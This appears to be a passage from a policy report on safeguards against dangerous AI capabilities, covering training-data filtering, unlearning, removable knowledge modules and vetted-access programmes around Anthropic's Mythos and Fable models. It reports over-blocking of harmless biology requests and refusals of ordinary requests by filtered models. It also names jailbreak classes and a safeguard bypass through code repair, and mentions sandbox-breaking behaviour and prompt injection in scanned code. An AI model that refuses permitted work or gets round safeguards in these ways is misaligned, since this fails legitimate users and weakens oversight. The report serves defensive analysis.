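Supplying the missing facts in the prompt was much more effective. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one then did well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

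### Finer filters

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was

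(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 67%.

Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction. The model had barely beaten guessing to begin with, so the result mainly shows that the filter removed something relevant without significant harm to the other abilities tested, including ordinary chemistry and biology. Such filters are also hard to judge in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents slightly worsened the results when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real documents.

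A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect of both methods grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

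Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. Let θ be the model's parameters, L its prediction error on some text, and ∇L the direction in which changing the parameters raises that error fastest. Ordinary training takes small steps in the opposite direction, with step size η:

θ ← θ − η∇L(retained text).

After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that raised the error on medical documents they had filtered out:

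θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where c sets the strength of the suppression. They then counted how much further training on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens and a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million.

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted retraining on 305 million. But the two tests measure different things. Much of the error in predicting medical papers probably comes from their style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. Even so, suppression increased the retraining needed 20-fold from such a low base that the new total, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the text the suppressed model had trained on.

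### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering the training data produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a biosecurity laboratory and the general public would need separately trained models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" for this reason. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed training a model so that text on an unwanted subject changes only a reserved part of it, which the developer can later delete.

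Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on Wikipedia in *Beyond Data Filtering*, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved a small part of every layer of a 254-million-parameter model. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

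This method works well despite labelling mistakes. In a separate test, the team treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than a million tokens of it. Once the reserved part had started to specialise in Spanish, training on the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. In the Wikipedia test, the method slowed learning of everything else by about 5–6%.

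In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, which uses a separate module for each subject. They tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so one training run allows 16 combinations. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed each subject about as well as data filtering did.

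When only half the training data had labels, GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing knowledge. With the relevant modules off, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. But a model at 60% of its training has still learned a good deal, so missing labels weaken GRAM too. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

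### How much came back after unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge usually comes back:

- In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), unlearned models that received further training reached more than 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same training.
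- In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model's score on news it was supposed to have forgotten rose from 40.2 to 58.1 after general training that was unlikely to include the articles.
- In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on harmless text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous subjects.

The last two results are a particular problem for developers because a customer could restore the knowledge by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless training can bring back forgotten content. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found the same in its experiments and suggests that this happened because further training mostly reversed the changes the erasure had made.

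Three of the studies compared their methods with the unlearning technique RMU. The table shows how much further training on the missing subject each method's model needed to match an unfiltered model, as a multiple of the amount for RMU.

| Study | RMU | Document filtering | Token filtering | Other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 1 | 6.5–7 | Not tested | 7 (removable part) |
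| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 1 | 1.5 | 13 | None |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 14 (suppression) |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data had already been filtered, which explains why filtering alone did worse in their test. Even without that study, the advantage of document filtering over unlearning still ranges from 1.5 to about 7, and O'Brien and colleagues put it at more than 10 compared with other methods. Filtering is more durable than unlearning in most of these tests, but nobody yet knows how much more durable it would be in a large commercial model.

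### Pathogens and software flaws

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Many facts about pathogens fit this description. Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

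Skill at finding software flaws is harder to filter out because it comes from ordinary programming skills, including the ability to repair code. Amazon's researchers used Claude Fable 5's ability to repair code to get past its safeguards. A developer could remove hacking guides and published exploits from the training data, but removing the skill itself would probably mean removing much of the code too.

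GRAM's cybersecurity module isn't evidence against this. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, while ordinary code was used to train the general part of the model. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, so they don't know whether switching off the module made the model worse at finding security flaws. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap heavily.

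Dangerous biology isn't always easy to separate from harmless biology either. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that harmful capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge. A filter that judges one document at a time would miss these combinations, much as a filter that reads one conversation at a time misses mosaic prompts.

As far as outsiders can tell, companies' use of filtering roughly follows this division. OpenAI filtered the training data of its 2025 open model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The practice isn't universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for individual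 harms to future work.

Some developers of models for biological sequences have left viral data out of training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. The paper says it is still unclear whether the results from language models apply to these systems.

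### What biologists lose

A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can't help someone develop a vaccine against one. Filters also remove harmless material by mistake. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such errors among the limits of filtering, along with its cost and the damage it can do to data quality.

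Glarou and Jaggi's results give some idea of the damage to neighbouring subjects. In their largest models, every method made correct answers to biology questions less probable. The loss was smallest with document filtering, somewhat larger with suppression and largest with RMU. These models are very small, and a larger one may recover more biology from the documents that remain.

If a classifier wrongly blocks a biologist, the developer can exempt that person, but an exemption doesn't help if the model never learned the material. To serve vetted users, the developer has to keep a second model trained with that knowledge or a removable module that contains it. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. They think this would be fairly cheap for a developer but still expensive for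 an attacker.

A model may also need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise requests about it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that removing knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. Rathi and Radford tested a version of this concern by training models to refuse medical questions. Their token-filtered model refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore make refusal training harder, but token filtering did not do so in this test.

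### Reasoning and search tools

A capable model might work out some of what its developers removed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through or from a handful of examples that a search tool finds. The models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and could do very little reasoning of this kind, so the results don't show whether a more capable model could recover the removed knowledge.

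O'Brien himself has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. In his view, developers of open models need a way to stop the models from reasoning about the dangerous subject even when the user supplies the facts, and nobody knows how to do this yet.

A model can work out some of the knowledge filtered from its training data, such as a consequence of chemistry it knows, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment that depends on unpredictable details. Filtering is therefore likely to stay effective longer for measurements and laboratory know-how than for general principles.

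Search tools weaken filtering more directly because they put the missing facts into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their test with abstracts. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing when a novice needs help combining several papers and working out why a procedure failed. A capable model may do this well even if it has just read about the subject for the first time.

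If a model trained without dangerous knowledge has to find or derive it, the model must write more about it along the way, and Rathi and Radford expect this to give classifiers more to detect. A company that runs its own model can use such classifiers and restrict what the search tool returns. Neither measure helps with an open model on someone else's computer, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the research, presents filtering training data mainly as a way to protect such models.

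### Jailbreaks that would work but yield little

DAN prompts, translations, past-tense questions, poems and prefills all work by getting the model to comply. They could still make a filtered model comply, so filtering closes none of these classes. But if the request depends on facts the model lacks and can't look up, the answer will be vague or wrong. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A wrong answer to a question about weapons may even delay an attacker who can't check it.

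The same poem could still get the same model to write ransomware or a fraudulent email, because those require only general programming and writing ability. Filtering also does little against a user who pastes in the relevant papers and asks for help with them. It doesn't protect against prompt injection either, since an agent needs no dangerous knowledge to forward someone's private email.

Many jailbreak tests would miss the benefit of filtering training data. Under the poetry study's scoring, for example, a filtered model that gave useless instructions could score as badly as one that gave working ones. To measure the benefit, testers have to check whether the answers are correct.

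## Strong capabilities limited to vetted users

If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of a model's training, vaccine researchers lose the model's help with it too. The developer can instead keep the capability and restrict who may use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, mostly for hacking skills, which software owners need as much as attackers do.

### A model the public never got

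Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

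Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The programme began with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access, and that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

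Outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not use even a perfect jailbreak on it. Access depends on who the user is, so rewording a prompt does not bypass the restriction. The restriction works as long as the partners don't misuse the model and nobody steals it or a partner's login.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5. At launch, its classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

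Mythos 5's safeguards also vary by user group. Glasswing partners received the model without the cyber safeguards. For biology researchers, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vetted microbiologist would get no extra help with hacking.

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of selected testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

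| Model | What the public can use | Who gets more | What keeps others out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing | Glasswing members | They have no access to the model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The model, with weaker models answering flagged requests | Glasswing members, later other vetted users | Classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model, without advanced cyber help | Testers chosen by OpenAI | Refusals and filters |

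### What a false positive costs under fallback

At launch, every request that Fable 5's classifiers flagged fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

Fallback makes mistakes cheaper. Suppose the strong model completes 60% of some kind of task and the weak one 50%, and a classifier wrongly blocks a share f of these tasks. If the service refuses them, the completion rate drops by

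f × 60 percentage points.

If the weaker model takes over, the rate drops by

f × (60 − 50) percentage points.

At these invented rates, a developer could block six times as many harmless requests for the same loss. This probably helped Anthropic accept such a wide safety margin on Fable 5.

Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of how much performance is lost to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the next versions, 75.3% against 74.6%. The average loss is small, but it falls almost entirely on people who work in the flagged subjects.

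Natural20's newsletter *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that programmers who use Fable 5 through the API get a blocked response unless they set up the fallback themselves.

When the classifier catches an attacker's request, the weaker model still answers it, so that model has to be weak enough in that subject to be safe. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Fable 5.2 was still sending cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 would have been a poor choice because, with its safeguards off, it rediscovered 81.3% of a set of published software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had kept for vetted organisations, rediscovered 78.3%.

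### The strong model is still behind the filter

With Fable 5, anyone who gets a request past the classifier reaches a Mythos-class model. Amazon's researchers did this within three days of the release, which led to the June suspension.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. Testers who did try, including the UK AI Security Institute, had more success, though a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

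Withholding Mythos Preview closed every class of jailbreak for people without access, while Fable 5's classifiers only made jailbreaks rarer and harder. But releasing Fable 5 gave the public a much better model for uses the classifiers didn't block. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with fallback on, ranked four points above Opus 4.8 on a general index of model ability.

### Biology on Fable 5

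Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

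It is hard to tell from a request whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier might well have flagged their questions.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would also block many harmless questions. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The choice drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

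On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on the revised rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology or drug development.

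Two sources describe the 85% drop differently. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, while *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, the overall drop was probably smaller, because the research questions were still falling back.

A developer can get such a drop by teaching the classifier to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, which doesn't reduce safety, or by making it block less of everything, which lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic describes doing some of both. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no rate of missed requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety margin it gave up.

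A classifier can't determine a virologist's intentions from a question about viruses, so working biologists needed a different solution. Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. Members use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay on. The programme later added Mythos 5.2.

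Anthropic also kept loosening Fable's filters. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. If this reduction and the earlier 85% reduction applied to the same traffic, blocks would now be at about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

How much biology Anthropic should block depends on how dangerous the model is, and Anthropic largely makes that judgement itself. It concluded that Mythos 5.1, though more capable than Mythos 5, did not reach the next tier of chemical and biological risk in its policy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this conclusion relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of it, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model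 to review for other risks. Anthropic has also said it found cases in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some scepticism about this claim.

### Who gets through the vetting

Anthropic's programme for security work is older and better documented. It used to offer one level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October 2026 it has offered three, which also cover Mythos models, and Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

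| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised practice attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

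An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. A firm that tests other companies' security must also provide further evidence, such as public credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top level.

Approval loosens the filters but doesn't remove them. All three levels forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and several other things, and Anthropic warns approved users that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

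### Approved users who misuse the model

An ID check establishes who an applicant is, but not what they will do later or whether an employer will monitor them. Applicants also mostly attest to their own security controls, including background checks at the two higher levels.

Anthropic therefore relies on monitoring after approval. By default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, and its safeguards look for patterns across many requests, which could catch a harmful project split into harmless-looking ones. However, some customers with an exemption can use the programme with no data retained. Anthropic is also testing a system in which customers will store the data themselves. Automated monitoring will still run on that data, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that a dishonest organisation would review its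 own use.

A thief can skip the vetting by stealing an approved user's login or API key, the secret string that identifies a program to the service. According to an Anthropic document that predates the Mythos models, the company pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials. The Cyber Verification Program also limits how long a stolen key is useful. Members at the Defense level have had to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, the Defense level bans long-lived keys and requires phishing-resistant login checks. The two higher levels already require API keys to be turned off in Anthropic's developer console.

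The number of members matters as much as these rules, because small risks add up across users as they do across an attacker's repeated tries. Suppose each user independently has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of misusing the access or having it stolen within a year. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 7% for a team of 75 and above 99% for 5,000 users. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that size, some misuse is close to certain, and the harm depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and how much one user can do before then.

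### Giving people the patch and keeping the model

Some defenders need only a model's findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that since August, corporate customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but can't prompt the model. Anthropic is working with security companies on similar products.

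This is an architectural restriction in the sense used for CaMeL. A customer can't persuade the model to write an exploit if the customer has no way to prompt it. Anthropic takes the same approach with firms that resell its models. These firms can apply to offer services in which their own staff run Claude and check what customers receive, but they can't yet apply to offer products that let customers prompt a model with the loosened safeguards.

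The scan is meant for code the customer owns, but a description of a flaw in widely used open-source software would help attackers as well as maintainers. The model also still reads the code it scans, so somebody could hide a prompt injection there. Whether the injection did any harm would depend on what the scanning system lets the model do.

### Defenders and researchers left outside

Individuals can apply only for Defense access, so independent researchers can't get approval to write exploits that prove flaws are real. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for clients. Reviews for the Red Team level are taking longer than the two-week target because of demand. In early September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with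 the government to include foreign ones.

Moussouris had these people in mind when she objected to the Fable 5 patch. Anthropic has since reduced the problem by letting Fable do more. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, which Fable 5 mostly wasn't, but requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. Fable 5.2 then reduced blocks on cyber requests by about another 60%. A user who only wants to find and fix flaws therefore has much less reason to apply than in June.

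But each step also lets the public model do work that was previously limited to vetted accounts. Finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, and Anthropic has decided that defenders gain more than attackers from help with finding flaws. If that judgment is wrong, Anthropic has given up protection that didn't depend on a classifier.

### How long the restriction buys

A company can restrict access only to its own models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Open-weight models are the main worry because anyone can download and run them privately without vetting.

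The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026 if the same lag applied from the date of its announcement. This estimate is rough because a lag measured on test tasks may not hold for the hardest flaws, and the lag may not stay the same length.

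Some evidence suggests that the models limited to vetted users remain ahead. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, a security firm determined that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. But Anthropic doesn't name the firm, and each of the remaining bugs was also found by at least one other model.

Distillation could shorten the lag. A competitor that trains on enough of Fable's answers can copy part of its ability into a model with no safeguards, without applying for Mythos. Anthropic says the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. That slows copying but doesn't stop a rival from developing the same ability on its own.

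Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before such models spread. By June its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. People still had to verify each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers and get a repair to users, which took longer than finding it. If a flaw is still unpatched when an equally capable open model appears, attackers will be able to find it as easily as Glasswing's partners did.
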